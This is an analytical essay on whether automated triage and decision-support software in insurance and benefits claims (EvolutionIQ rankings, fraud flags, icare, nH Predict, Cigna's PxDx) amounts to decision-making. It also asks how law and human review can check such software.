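Insurers can fairly object that detailed explanations would help people cheat. If an insurer disclosed that it investigates any theft claim made without a receipt within 30 days of buying a policy, a fraudster could wait until day 31 and forge a receipt. UK firms may already withhold personal data to the extent that releasing it would be likely to harm the prevention or detection of crime, and Australian law has exceptions for suspected unlawful activity. The procedure in the Court of Justice ruling, in which an authority or court sees the disputed information first, could also protect a fraud model whose features are trade secrets.

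The objection is much weaker for most other triage. The worker can't exploit a recovery forecast by learning which surgery date it used, because the hospital has a record of the operation. Even in fraud cases, an insurer could disclose the facts it relied on without revealing the program's weights or threshold. If a claimant knew that the program had matched her address to an earlier claim, she could explain that a previous tenant made it. Some conflict remains, because an innocent person under suspicion most needs an explanation but may be the least likely to get one while the investigation is open.

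The more damaging objection is that few people use these rights. If a faulty model wrongly ended 500 disability claims and one claimant in 20 contested the result and won, 475 people would still be without their benefits. ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) warns that people with certain disabilities or in precarious finances may be less able to understand or challenge an automated decision. These people make up a large share of those who claim on disability cover or ask for hardship relief.

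Supporters can reply that take-up depends partly on how firms design the process. Calling the number on a letter that names the surgery date is much easier for the worker than reading a privacy policy and filing a formal data request. Firms can also learn from the few who complain. Under UK financial rules, firms should look for the root causes of complaints and consider whether customers who haven't complained lost out too. If the 25 successful claimants all had second operations, the insurer could search its files for other claimants who did and reopen their claims without waiting for them to ask.

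## When does sorting a claim amount to deciding it?

The four views first disagree about triage itself. Suppose the warehouse worker's insurer never lets software end a benefit but lets it choose which long-term claims an examiner will reopen this week. A rule that a qualified person must make every refusal doesn't cover that choice, because nobody has refused anything yet. A right to contest automated decisions may not cover it either. People who think existing duties are enough believe those duties already cover triage, since insurers have always had to choose which files to read first and answer for the result, whatever method they use. Supporters of system testing reply that the choice of file can do much to determine the result.

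Private disability insurance is a good case for comparing these positions because long-term claims stay open for years, and the insurer must repeatedly decide which ones to re-examine.

### Ranking disability claims

Reliance Standard Life, a large American provider of group benefits, was the first customer of the claims software supplier EvolutionIQ. EvolutionIQ's undated case study, *Transforming STD and LTD with AI-Powered Claims Guidance*, describes how the insurer used to handle short-term disability (STD) and long-term disability (LTD) claims. Supervisors assigned short-term claims to examiners by hand, typically after looking at one or two factors. Long-term claims were scheduled for review every one or two years, so someone who recovered soon after a review could keep receiving benefits for a long time.

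The software now sorts short-term claims into three streams. Simple claims go on a fast track, complex ones go to examiners who can give them more time, and those likely to outlast short-term cover go to different specialists. The software reads free-text notes as well as forms, and finds an average of 14.5 diagnosis codes per claim, against 2.5 in the structured data.

The software re-ranks all the insurer's long-term claims every day and points examiners to those most likely to resolve. Several versions of the case study describe this target differently. One refers to claimants with the most potential for "improved work function", another to "avoidable" claims. These will often be the same people, but a claim can also be easy to close because a doctor is slow to send records or because the policy's test is about to become harder to meet.

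That second possibility is common. Many American policies pay for the first two years if the claimant can't do her own job, and after that only if she can't do any job that suits her training and experience. EvolutionIQ's *How Reliance Matrix Cut LTD Durations and Boosted Early Resolutions* (2025) (Reliance Matrix is the insurer's newer brand name) describes guiding examiners to the right claims around the two-year mark and referring claimants earlier for vocational help. The warehouse worker can't lift boxes but might manage a desk job. An early referral could get her retrained before her benefits are at risk. It could also help the insurer have a case ready for stopping her benefits when the test changes.

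EvolutionIQ reports that Reliance closed four times as many of its mature long-term claims as before. Senior examiners accepted 85% of the software's referrals, and 30% of referrals resolved within three to five months, up from 5%. The insurer's reserves fell by an eight-figure sum.

Examiners agreed that 85% of the claims the software referred deserved an investigation into whether the claimant still qualified, not that the benefits should stop. They turned down the other 15%, which suggests they weren't accepting referrals blindly. The case study doesn't define "resolved". If it means closed, around 55 of every 100 people the software referred went through an investigation that had not ended their claim five months later.

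The fall in reserves is even weaker evidence that the closures were right. A reserve is money an insurer sets aside for payments it expects to make. For a claimant who receives $2,500 a month and has ten years of cover left, it would be about $300,000, ignoring interest. Closing 34 such claims would release just over $10 million, whether the claimants had recovered or had lost benefits they were still entitled to.

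The fourfold rise in closures has the same weakness. Claims close when the person goes back to work, but also when the person dies, reaches the policy's age limit, accepts a lump sum or loses a dispute. EvolutionIQ doesn't separate these, give the starting figure, or report how many claimants appealed and how many were working a year later.

EvolutionIQ says claimants gain too. It reports that 43% fewer short-term claims turned into long-term ones, and argues that reducing this number helps people get the right care earlier and return to work sooner. It also says that examiners stopped bothering people whose conditions were stable, and that people who did move to long-term cover got their money faster, by 17% in one version of the case study and 33% in another. In EvolutionIQ's *Reliance Matrix's Chief Claims Officer on AI* (2023), Scott Boutin of Reliance Matrix said that the work "is not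 about closing claims" and that recertifying a claim (confirming that the person still qualifies) is just as important. He may well mean it, but he also credited the software with the fall in reserves, and recertifying claims doesn't reduce reserves. A count of recertified claims would support his point better than any of the published figures.

Other insurers have followed. EvolutionIQ describes a 12-week pilot at one of the five largest US disability insurers, where an examiner found a resolved claim that had sat open for weeks. The company lists fewer "unnecessary payments" and quicker escalation of suspicious cases among the results, but gives no figures. Coverager's *The Standard expands partnership with EvolutionIQ* reports that another insurer, The Standard, is extending the software to all its disability products after first using it in 2024.

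A ranking largely determines which claimants are exposed to examiners' mistakes, even though it is not itself a refusal. Suppose that each time an examiner fully reviews a valid long-term claim, there is a 3% chance of wrongly ending it. If examiners review the warehouse worker's claim every two years, her risk is about 1.5% a year. If the ranking brings her claim up three times a year, her risk is almost 9%, although the examiners are no more careless. A claimant whose claim the software does not bring up for review faces hardly any risk.

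### Honest people behind a fraud flag

Fraud flags can delay people before they have received any money. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claims, of which 200 are fraudulent. Its model flags 160 of those 200, a good detection rate, but also 490 of the 9,800 honest claims, or 5%. About three in four of the 650 flagged claims therefore come from honest people.

The model is still useful. A flagged claim is 12 times as likely to be fraudulent as the average claim (25% against 2%), so an insurer with time to investigate 650 files does much better to choose flagged claims than to pick at random. But an insurer that treated every flag as a finding of fraud would be wrong three times out of four. If each investigation takes three weeks, the honest claimants wait a combined 1,470 extra weeks. A driver might spend those three weeks with a dented door, while the warehouse worker has neither wages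 nor benefits.

Someone at the insurer chose this balance by setting the threshold. With a stricter threshold, the model might flag 120 of the fraudulent claims and 147 of the honest ones. If the average fraudulent claim costs $5,000, the insurer would lose another $200,000 to spare 343 honest people an investigation, or about $580 per person. People can reasonably disagree about whether that is worth paying, but whoever decides is choosing how to treat those 343 people and will probably never open their files. The burden may also fall more heavily on some groups than others, a separate problem that takes an audit to detect.

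### Automated triage at icare

Evidence from New South Wales indicates that sorting claims can hurt people even when no claim is refused. A government agency there, icare, runs the Nominal Insurer, which has about 74% of the state's workers' compensation market. In January 2018, icare introduced automated triage and had a single company, EML, manage almost all new cases.

An algorithm, backed by triage specialists, sorted each claim into one of five segments using the limited information available when the claim arrived. Workers in two segments, Empower and Guide, had no case manager, on the assumption that they would recover within weeks with little help. The agency wanted a less adversarial system and accepted most claims provisionally so treatment could start at once.

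Fewer people then got back to work. Dore (2019), in *Independent reviewer report on the Nominal Insurer*, found that 84% of injured workers surveyed in 2019 had returned to work at some point, down from 93% in 2018 and 96% in 2016. The share who were in work when surveyed fell from 83% to 73%. The 2019 survey covered 613 of the insurer's claimants and had a margin of error of about three percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

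EY's *Compliance and Performance Review of the Nominal Insurer* (2019), written to support Dore's review, examined 122 claim files and found that about 40% had gone into the wrong support category, which delayed treatment the workers needed. Someone could have corrected these errors quickly, but the workers most likely to need moving out of the wrong category often had no case manager. One submission to Dore described a claim that sat in Empower and Guide for up to ten months before a specialist took it over. Within weeks, it turned out that the worker needed surgery.

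It is hard to say how much of the decline triage caused. Dore concluded that the new claims model was the main cause, but that model included much more than an algorithm. EML was about 40 people short in November 2018, its case managers often lacked experience with injury claims, and Dore put its staff turnover at 22.7% a month. EY's reviewers could also see what happened later in each file, which can make an early mistake look more obvious than it was at the time. The agency, icare, blamed factors outside its control. In a submission to a later inquiry, it said return-to-work performance had improved steadily from mid-2019 until COVID-19.

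The review is still evidence against the view that triage only puts work in order. A rule requiring a qualified person to confirm every refusal would not have helped the worker who waited ten months, because no one was attending to the claim. EY also found that EML was paying some claims without proper investigation, so the same system could give one person too little help and another too little scrutiny.

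Complaints from claimants might not have revealed the problem either. In the 2019 survey, injured workers rated their treatment about as fair as in 2018, or fairer. The state regulator noticed the decline in its outcome data, and at first suspected that the data were wrong. The agency's own return-to-work rate looked better because it included people who had never taken time off. This case supports the UK regulator's preference for watching outcomes, as long as the regulator chooses the measure.

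icare now uses six companies to manage claims. Its *Claims service provider quarterly performance data user guide* says that icare has published comparisons of their return-to-work results since November 2023. The comparisons help show which company does better, but not whether the triage sorted people correctly.

### Where the law draws the line

Under European data protection law, the special rights over automated decisions apply only if there is a decision, it is "based solely on automated processing", and it has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. Read literally, this favours an insurer that says its human examiner made the decision, regardless of how the claim reached that examiner.

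*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU), widened that reading. Lawyers call the case SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ, who then asked SCHUFA what information it held on her. The agency gave her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

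The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency could refuse OQ an explanation by saying it had decided nothing, and the lender generally couldn't give one because it wouldn't know how the score worked.

The ruling depended on the referring German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, pointed out that this finding made the score a decision. If fewer than a third of Reliance's referrals resolve within five months, a referral falls well short of ending benefits in almost all cases, so the worker probably couldn't treat the ranking as the decision to stop paying her. A forecast like nH Predict's would come closer to being a decision if staff followed it nearly every time.

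She would have a better argument about the referral itself. Examiners at Reliance accepted most of the software's referrals, and an insurer that withholds payment while it investigates significantly affects the claimant. If her payments continue and she only has to fill in more forms, she would probably lose. An insurer that built its own software could also try to distinguish SCHUFA, because the Court was worried that information would be out of reach when two companies were involved, and this insurer would hold all of it.

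Australia's disclosure duty has a lower threshold, since it also covers software that does something "substantially and directly related" to a decision that a person makes. A recovery forecast that the examiner relies on to end the benefits seems to meet both conditions. A daily ranking is harder to classify. Its effect is substantial, because without it the examiner might not have opened the file for another year. But the insurer could argue that the ranking isn't directly related to the decision, since a whole investigation comes between them. Even if the duty covers the ranking, the worker would gain only a general statement in a privacy policy.

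Colorado's new test describes triage best. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) says the state replaced its rules on "high-risk" AI systems with duties that apply when software "materially influences" an important decision about someone. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, software meets this test if its output is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking, scoring or recommending. If the decision goes against the person, the firm has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the software played. The person can then ask to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, to have someone reconsider the decision.

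The hard case arises when the software and a careful examiner reach the same answer. Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) describes how the state proposed in October to handle this for automated decision-making technology. If the decision-maker saw a person's score or ranking and made a decision consistent with it, the rules would presume that the software had influenced the decision. The firm could rebut this by showing, for example, that the decision-maker had independently analysed substantial primary evidence, such as medical records. The state had earlier asked for comments on two possible standards. Under one, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Seeks Input on Proposed AI Regs Ahead of Rulemaking Hearing* (2026), a firm could have pointed to a judgement that the decision-maker recorded before seeing the output.

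Businesses thought the presumption went too far. National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) gives the example of a tool that scores staff for promotion, where the presumption would apply even if the manager interviewed everyone and read all their files. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked the state to narrow the presumption to match the statute. Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that some speakers at an October hearing wanted the test to depend on whether people had actually relied on the software.

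That dispute makes sense for a promotion, where every candidate is up for a decision anyway. It fits disability claims less well. An examiner could truthfully show that they had read all of a worker's records and formed their own opinion before ending her benefits. But the ranking had already affected her by sending the examiner her file instead of another worker's, and evidence of careful reading doesn't address that selection.

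The Colorado law also leaves out much of what insurers do. It excludes activities relating to fraud-prevention technologies, so it might not help the 490 honest people in the example. It excludes administrative routing and workflow management when they are low-stakes or routine and don't materially influence access to a service, which leaves open the question of when routing does influence access. And an insurer subject to Colorado's existing insurance law on algorithms and unfair discrimination counts as complying with the new Act in its insurance business. The best-drafted test of the four could therefore not apply to a disabled worker's insurer in Denver.

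Borrowers may be better protected. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the rules Colorado adopted on 19 November expressly cover what happens after a loan is made. It advises firms to check their use of AI in repayment arrangements, which would include software that sorts hardship applications. But the state can't enforce the Act yet. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that xAI, which is challenging the Act, has 28 days from the rules' adoption to ask a court to block it, and that a court order prevents enforcement until 14 days after the ruling on that request.

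If every change of rank counted as a decision, an insurer that ranks 20,000 open claims daily could make 20,000 decisions a day, and few people would read the notices. Colorado avoids this by requiring an individual explanation only after an adverse outcome. That works when a benefit is stopped, but it probably wouldn't help someone like the injured worker in New South Wales, whose claim was open the whole time. It might be better to require notice whenever rerouting a claim delays someone's money or treatment, or starts an investigation, even if no refusal follows.

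### Comparing similar claims on different routes

How strict the rule should be depends on how often the same claim would have ended differently if the software had sent it somewhere else. An insurer could measure this by leaving a random sample of long-term claims on the old review calendar while the software ranked the rest. People in the sample would be treated as all claimants were before the software arrived. If examiners ended 8% of claims in the calendar group and 12% in the ranked group, about 900 claims in each would usually be enough to distinguish the difference from chance.

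The insurer would then have to find out what happened to the people whose claims it closed. If most of those affected by the extra closures were back at work a year later, the software had found claimants who no longer qualified, and the case for leaving triage alone would be much stronger. If many were still too ill to work, or won their appeals, the ranking had led to refusals that would not otherwise have happened, and it would be hard to describe it as just a way of scheduling the examiners' work.

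Insurers that won't randomise could compare people on either side of a threshold. If a model refers every claim that scores 80 or more to an investigator, claimants who score 79 and 80 are nearly alike, but only those who score 80 are referred. A consistent difference in how long they wait, or how often the insurer refuses them, is probably an effect of the referral. The same method could have compared injured workers in New South Wales who only just missed getting a case manager with those who only just got one. An insurer that introduces the software one product at a time can also compare claims in products that have it with claims in products that don't have it yet.

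With fraud flags, an insurer could also mix some randomly chosen unflagged claims into the investigators' queue without telling them which were which. This would delay the people who made those claims, so the number should be small and their payments should continue where possible. If investigators refused these claims at nearly the same rate as flagged ones, most of the refusals would come from the investigation itself, not from anything the model had detected.

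## Does human review change the outcome?

All four views rely on a person at some point, and they offer much less protection if that person nearly always does what the software suggests. The two best-documented examples, nH Predict and PxDx, come from American health insurance. In both cases, the company says doctors refused coverage.

### nH Predict and the target date

Staff at naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020, enter a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities, such as how much help the patient needs to reach the toilet, into a tool called nH Predict. The tool finds similar people among 6 million past patients and predicts the patient's length of stay in a nursing home and discharge date, according to Ross and Herman (2023), who investigated it for the medical news site STAT. It predicted a 17-day stay for a man in his eighties with a broken shoulder,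 heart failure and kidney disease.

The database records how long people stayed, which may differ from how long they needed to stay. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies algorithmic bias, told Ross and Herman that some patients leave nursing homes because they can't pay. A forecast could therefore match past stays closely and still be too short for someone who needs more care.

A care coordinator, often a nurse or therapist, collects the patient's records and can approve more days but can't refuse them. If the coordinator isn't sure the patient still qualifies, a doctor serving as medical director decides. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over the tool, says that coordinators use the forecast to help set review dates and that medical directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient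 without relying on the forecast. NaviHealth has about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors.

On paper, this is what people who want humans to make refusals are asking for, but internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained show that naviHealth also gave coordinators a target for staying close to the forecast. In 2022, their patients' total days were supposed to be within 3% of the prediction, and in 2023 within less than 1%. If the software allotted ten patients 100 days in total, the 2023 target let them stay no more than 101. If one of them needed eight extra days of intravenous antibiotics, the other nine would have to leave a total of at least seven days early for the coordinator to meet the target.

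The 2023 figure included patients who soon went back to hospital, so a failed recovery could help a coordinator meet the target.

An honest coordinator with an accurate forecast would still often miss such a target by chance. Suppose a coordinator handles 500 patients a year, the average stay is 17 days, and individual stays typically run eight days over or under the forecast. Even if the forecasts were right on average, the yearly total would exceed the forecast by more than 1% in about three years out of ten. The coordinator could avoid this only by getting some patients out sooner.

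Amber Lynch, a former coordinator, told Ross and Herman that naviHealth fired her for missing goals, including one for length of stay. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, which she blamed on her caseload. UnitedHealth said it was false that naviHealth used the tool to deny care or encouraged staff to do so. A naviHealth spokesperson said that the length-of-stay target was one of several measures, that supervisors looked into why when someone missed it, and that they didn't apply it to individual patients' care.

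Coordinators' performance targets could affect patients even if coordinators refuse nothing. A coordinator can keep a patient in care by approving more days. If approving them puts the coordinator's job at risk, more cases will reach a doctor who can refuse. In the lawsuit, UnitedHealth Group opposes handing over the coordinators' performance measures, arguing that coordinators refuse nothing and so their targets can't show how doctors decide. Whatever its merit in court, that argument doesn't account for the effect of targets on which cases reach a doctor.

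Coordinators who wanted patients to stay lacked the authority to decide, and doctors sometimes overruled them. In 2021, according to Ross and Herman, employees complained internally that medical directors were ending payment for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor replied that one of these doctors "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager later said that the company had been unaware of the complaints and that it trained its doctors to read every document.

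Records from an earlier case also raise doubts about the claim that doctors don't rely on the forecast. In 2019, before UnitedHealth owned naviHealth, the tool predicted that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, could leave her nursing home after 16.6 days. A naviHealth medical director cited that number when he or she concluded that Walter no longer qualified, and her insurer, which was not UnitedHealth, stopped paying on the 17th day. One case can't show how often this happened or whether practice has since changed.

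The tool probably reduced care overall. *The AIgorithm That Said No*, from the American Council on Science and Health, cites a peer-reviewed study that found a 13% reduction in post-acute care coverage. Ross and Herman report that executives at naviHealth's parent company claimed average savings of more than 20% per episode of care. Neither figure shows which patients left too soon, and some of the care cut may have been unnecessary, since several former employees thought the forecasts were useful and objected only to how managers applied them.

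### PxDx and the 1.2-second review

Cigna's PxDx compares the procedure and diagnosis codes on a doctor's bill with Cigna's list and makes no predictions. Cigna pays automatically when the codes match and sends other claims to a medical director. Cigna (2023) said the process had sped up payments to doctors for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures.

Citing internal Cigna documents, ProPublica reported that the company's doctors used PxDx to refuse more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One spreadsheet listed how many PxDx cases each medical director had handled, and former Cigna doctors said that these were all refusals. Doctors also received monthly scorecards showing how fast they had cleared such cases.

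The 1.2 seconds is an average over many claims, because the doctors signed refusals in batches. Nobody seems to have timed a doctor reading a single file. One former Cigna doctor said it took about ten seconds to submit 50 refusals, or about 0.2 seconds each.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours. One medical director alone refused 121,000 claims in the two months. Spending five minutes on each would have taken her about 10,000 hours, or roughly five years of full-time work. She is very unlikely to have considered the patients individually. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the system, said that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

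Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. Cigna says on its website that medical directors review the claims whose codes don't match. It also says that it uses PxDx for about 50 tests and procedures, only after treatment, and automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks. A doctor who entered the wrong code can correct it and resubmit the claim. If the 94% also held in 2022, the 300,000 refusals came from around 5 million claims.

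Cigna also says that PxDx matches codes and involves no algorithms, AI or machine learning. Cigna is right that the system doesn't learn from data, but matching codes by a fixed rule is an algorithm in the ordinary sense. Whether PxDx counts as an algorithm or AI has little bearing on whether a doctor considered the claim. Elizabeth Edwards of the National Health Law Program told Bloomberg Government that very simple algorithms or rules cause much of the harm (*AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat*, 2025).

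Cost explains much of why the reviews were so quick. Former executives told ProPublica that handling a refusal properly could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list, it expected to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. Reviewing each claim properly would have cost more than it saved. Cigna could have kept paying for the test without review, as it had before, but it added the test to the list.

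### Experiments with good and bad advice

Neither company has published what its doctors would have decided without the software. Experiments can measure how advice changes decisions because researchers control the advice and know the right answer. They can also distinguish automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, from algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good.

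The best large experiment on lending and hiring found mixed results. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The researchers first asked 528 members of the public to add up numbers and to play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. They then trained models on the results to predict who would make a good employee or borrower.

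Each professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 of these pairs, and was paid according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. The researchers gave 460 professionals no advice. Another 474 got advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 got it from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the advice might lead them to discriminate.

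The warning made little difference, as people followed the generic model about as often as the fair one. Without advice, the professionals had slightly favoured women. With the generic model, they discriminated against women and Italians. The fair model removed the gender gap but not the nationality bias.

However, the participants didn't follow either model very closely. Even when a model gave a clear recommendation, they followed it only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Participants ignored much of the good advice, but the bad advice still shifted their preference from women to men. The Commission's own summary (EU Policy Lab, 2025) concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination.

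Claims reviewers may defer more than the professionals in the experiment, who each had to pick an applicant and so had no default to accept. A doctor signing PxDx refusals could accept a whole batch with one click but had to open a file to disagree.

Ben Green and Yiling Chen found similar problems with risk scores in *Disparate Interactions* (2019). They asked people online to predict whether criminal defendants would be arrested again or miss court before trial. Those who saw a risk score still predicted less accurately than the score alone. They couldn't judge the score's accuracy, and it affected their predictions differently for Black and white defendants. The participants were members of the public rather than judges, so the results are stronger evidence about ordinary judgement than about trained reviewers.

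Later research suggests that the benefit of adding a person depends on whether the person or the AI is better at the task. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) summarises a review by Vaccaro and others of more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision tasks. The combination did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people, but improved results otherwise.

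This is a reason to put reviewers where they know something the software doesn't. An examiner who can call the warehouse worker's surgeon has information that a recovery forecast lacks, while someone who double-checks whether a storm caused a power cut may only add mistakes. The review of experiments doesn't show that human review is useless, because it used the better of the person and the machine as its standard, and an insurer often doesn't know in advance which is better.

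The closest recent evidence on benefits work is a randomised experiment with caseworkers at Los Angeles nonprofits, who help people apply for food assistance and other public programmes. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested how a chatbot's suggestions affected the guidance these caseworkers gave. Without the chatbot, caseworkers answered 49% of the questions correctly. The researchers varied the chatbot's accuracy from 53% to 100% to see the effects of both correct and incorrect suggestions.

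Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that a chatbot raised caseworkers' accuracy by an average of 40%, with the biggest gains on the hardest cases. If that is a proportional rise from 49%, they got about 69% right. This is good evidence that software can improve human decisions in a field with complicated rules. But a refusal rule depends on how much people improve the software's decisions, which this result doesn't measure. Caseworkers also want their clients to receive benefits, while a claims examiner works for the company that pays. Caseworkers' use of the chatbot tended to decline during a 14-week pilot, so results from a short test may not last.

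### Why a high acceptance rate proves little

Examiners at Reliance accepted 85% of the software's referrals, which could mean that the referrals were good or that the examiners weren't checking them carefully. Even a much higher acceptance rate wouldn't show which explanation was right.

Suppose software recommends ending 1,000 disability claims and is wrong about 50 of them. A careful examiner catches 40 of the 50 errors and mistakenly rejects 10 sound recommendations. Another examiner has heard that regulators look for overrides, so he rejects every twentieth recommendation without reading it. Both accept 950 recommendations, or 95%, but the careful examiner wrongly ends 10 claims and the other wrongly ends about 47.

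An insurer could test whether examiners catch wrong recommendations by taking closed claims whose correct outcome is known, attaching a wrong recommendation to some of them, and mixing them into the examiners' normal work. Out of 100 planted errors, a careful examiner might catch about 80, while one who accepts almost every recommendation might catch about 5. The insurer would also have to include closed claims with correct recommendations, or an examiner who rejected everything would get a perfect score. No claimant would lose money in the test, because these claims have already been settled.

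*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) measured whether people could tell if a plan and draft written by AI contained errors. An insurer could test examiners the same way with summaries of medical records. For instance, it could remove the second operation from the warehouse worker's summary and see whether the examiner finds it in the full file.

An insurer could ask examiners to record a decision before they see the software's recommendation. Suppose an examiner reads 1,000 files and disagrees with the software on 200. After seeing its recommendations, she changes 150 of those decisions to match and keeps the other 50. Her final acceptance rate is 95%, but her initial decisions let the insurer see the 150 changes, which that rate alone would not show. To find out whether the changes were improvements, the insurer would need a panel to decide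 those 200 cases without seeing either answer.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) used this design with doctors answering medical questions. Each doctor answered alone and then again with advice from a language model. When the doctor was wrong and the model was right, the doctor switched to the correct answer 64.3% of the time. When the doctor was right and the model was wrong, the doctor kept the correct answer 64.6% of the time, and so abandoned it about a third of the time. The 64.6% figure is rather uncertain, with a range of 51% to 78%. An acceptance rate alone would not have shown that doctors were giving up correct answers.

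Deciding first can also lead people to reject correct suggestions. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), some people who had formed a strong opinion while reading a long text then rejected a correct suggestion. For other questions, the suggestion helped people find something they had missed. An examiner who has read 600 pages and decided that the warehouse worker has recovered may be reluctant to go back when the software points to a second operation. Insurers could limit this problem by having examiners decide first only on a random sample of files, which would be enough to measure how much the software influences them.

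### Conditions for effective review

A reviewer plausibly needs enough time, useful evidence, authority to disagree, no penalty for disagreeing, and feedback about past decisions. The experiments most directly support the need for useful evidence and feedback. The case for the other three rests more on how firms have behaved.

Reviewers need enough time to read a patient's records, and nobody can do that in 1.2 seconds. A naviHealth coordinator who normally had 27 patients but had 40 in one recent week told Ross and Herman that it was impossible to process everyone correctly. But more time won't help much if reviewers spend it reading a summary that points them to the wrong answer.

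What a reviewer sees beside a recommendation can greatly affect the decision, and more material isn't always better. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* found that supporting citations made doctors more likely to accept a language model's advice, whether it was right or wrong. Doctors who had initially been wrong accepted correct advice 77% of the time with citations, up from 34% without them. Doctors who had initially been right resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time with citations, down from 92%.

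This finding matters for insurers because software that summarises a claim can easily attach a page number to every statement. An examiner may trust a summary that lists "surgery on 3 March, page 214" and miss a later operation on page 530. The finding supports, but doesn't test, the proposal by Mello and colleagues that clinicians assess complex health requests without an AI summary.

Showing people arguments for both possible answers looks more promising. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people estimated how likely an AI's answer was to be right, before and after they saw it. Those who also saw arguments the AI had written for both answers moved less towards its choice. Starting from 50%, the average shift would have taken them to about 74%, compared with 83% for people who saw no arguments. The group that saw arguments was also more accurate when the AI was wrong, but this finding comes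 from an exploratory analysis and needs further testing.

For the warehouse worker, this would mean giving the examiner the strongest case for continuing her benefits as well as the case for ending them. An insurer could do this cheaply with a language model, and that seems a better use of the model than having it write a single confident summary.

Prompting people to think harder has weaker support. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* compared prompts about the assumptions behind an AI's plan, "what if" prompts, both together, and no prompt. People given the assumptions prompt judged errors slightly more accurately than those given the "what if" prompt. No other difference was statistically significant, including the one between the assumptions prompt and no prompt. Requiring examiners to tick a box that says "I have considered the alternatives"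 probably won't do better.

Reviewers can't correct a result they have no authority to change, as naviHealth's coordinators found when doctors overruled them. But authority alone isn't enough. The professionals in the European experiment were free to reject the generic model's advice, and it still led them to discriminate. In interviews with Gaudeul and colleagues, participants asked for better guidance on when to override. They also said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, so an insurer that wants reviewers to disagree with the software when they see fit has to make that clear to them.

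**No penalty for disagreeing.** The evidence from naviHealth is worrying, but it comes mainly from former employees and internal documents, not from an experiment comparing staff with and without targets. Experiments show that people change how much they rely on AI when they think their reliance will affect their reputation. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers classifying images followed AI recommendations less when an evaluator could see how much they relied on them. Reliance fell by 4 percentage points in one comparison and 8 in another, and accuracy fell by nearly 3 points in one of the two.

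Those workers seem to have worried about looking too dependent on AI, while naviHealth's coordinators had reason to fear disagreeing with it. Both pressures can make decisions worse. An insurer that rewarded examiners for a high override rate would be making the opposite mistake to naviHealth's, by pushing them to disagree with the software even when it is right. It would do better to judge examiners on whether they catch planted errors, which rewards them for agreeing when the software is right and disagreeing when it is wrong.

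People can learn how far to trust software if someone tells them when it was wrong. In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants saw the right answer after each question and adjusted their reliance to the AI's accuracy within a few rounds. They showed little sign that they could recognise bad advice from the way the AI presented it. According to the paper, such feedback may be rare in real life, where people usually consult an AI about things they don't already know.

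Claims staff are in much the same position. The former naviHealth employees said they didn't always know what happened to patients after payment stopped. An examiner who ends the warehouse worker's benefits may never learn that she couldn't return to work. The insurer could contact a sample of such claimants six months later and give the results to the examiners who closed their claims. These follow-ups would cost little compared with the claims, and would give examiners a reason to trust the forecast or check it more carefully.

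## Do existing duties catch failures in time? The record of bank hardship systems

Hundreds of people asked Westpac, one of Australia's four major banks, for relief on their loans, but their applications never arrived, so even a careful reviewer couldn't have helped them. Their case is probably the best available test of the view that firms' existing duties are enough. The best-documented failures in hardship handling come from file transfers, a faulty formula and a standard form rather than trained models, and from staff who saw that something was wrong and didn't pursue it.

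These failures still matter for AI triage. A model can rank only the hardship applications it receives, and it would probably receive them through the same sort of ageing systems. The same duties would also apply to a model, so the record with simple software gives some indication of how quickly they would bring a model's faults to light. Those faults may take longer to find, because a borrower ranked too low still appears in the queue, whereas a missing application is easy to recognise once someone looks for it.

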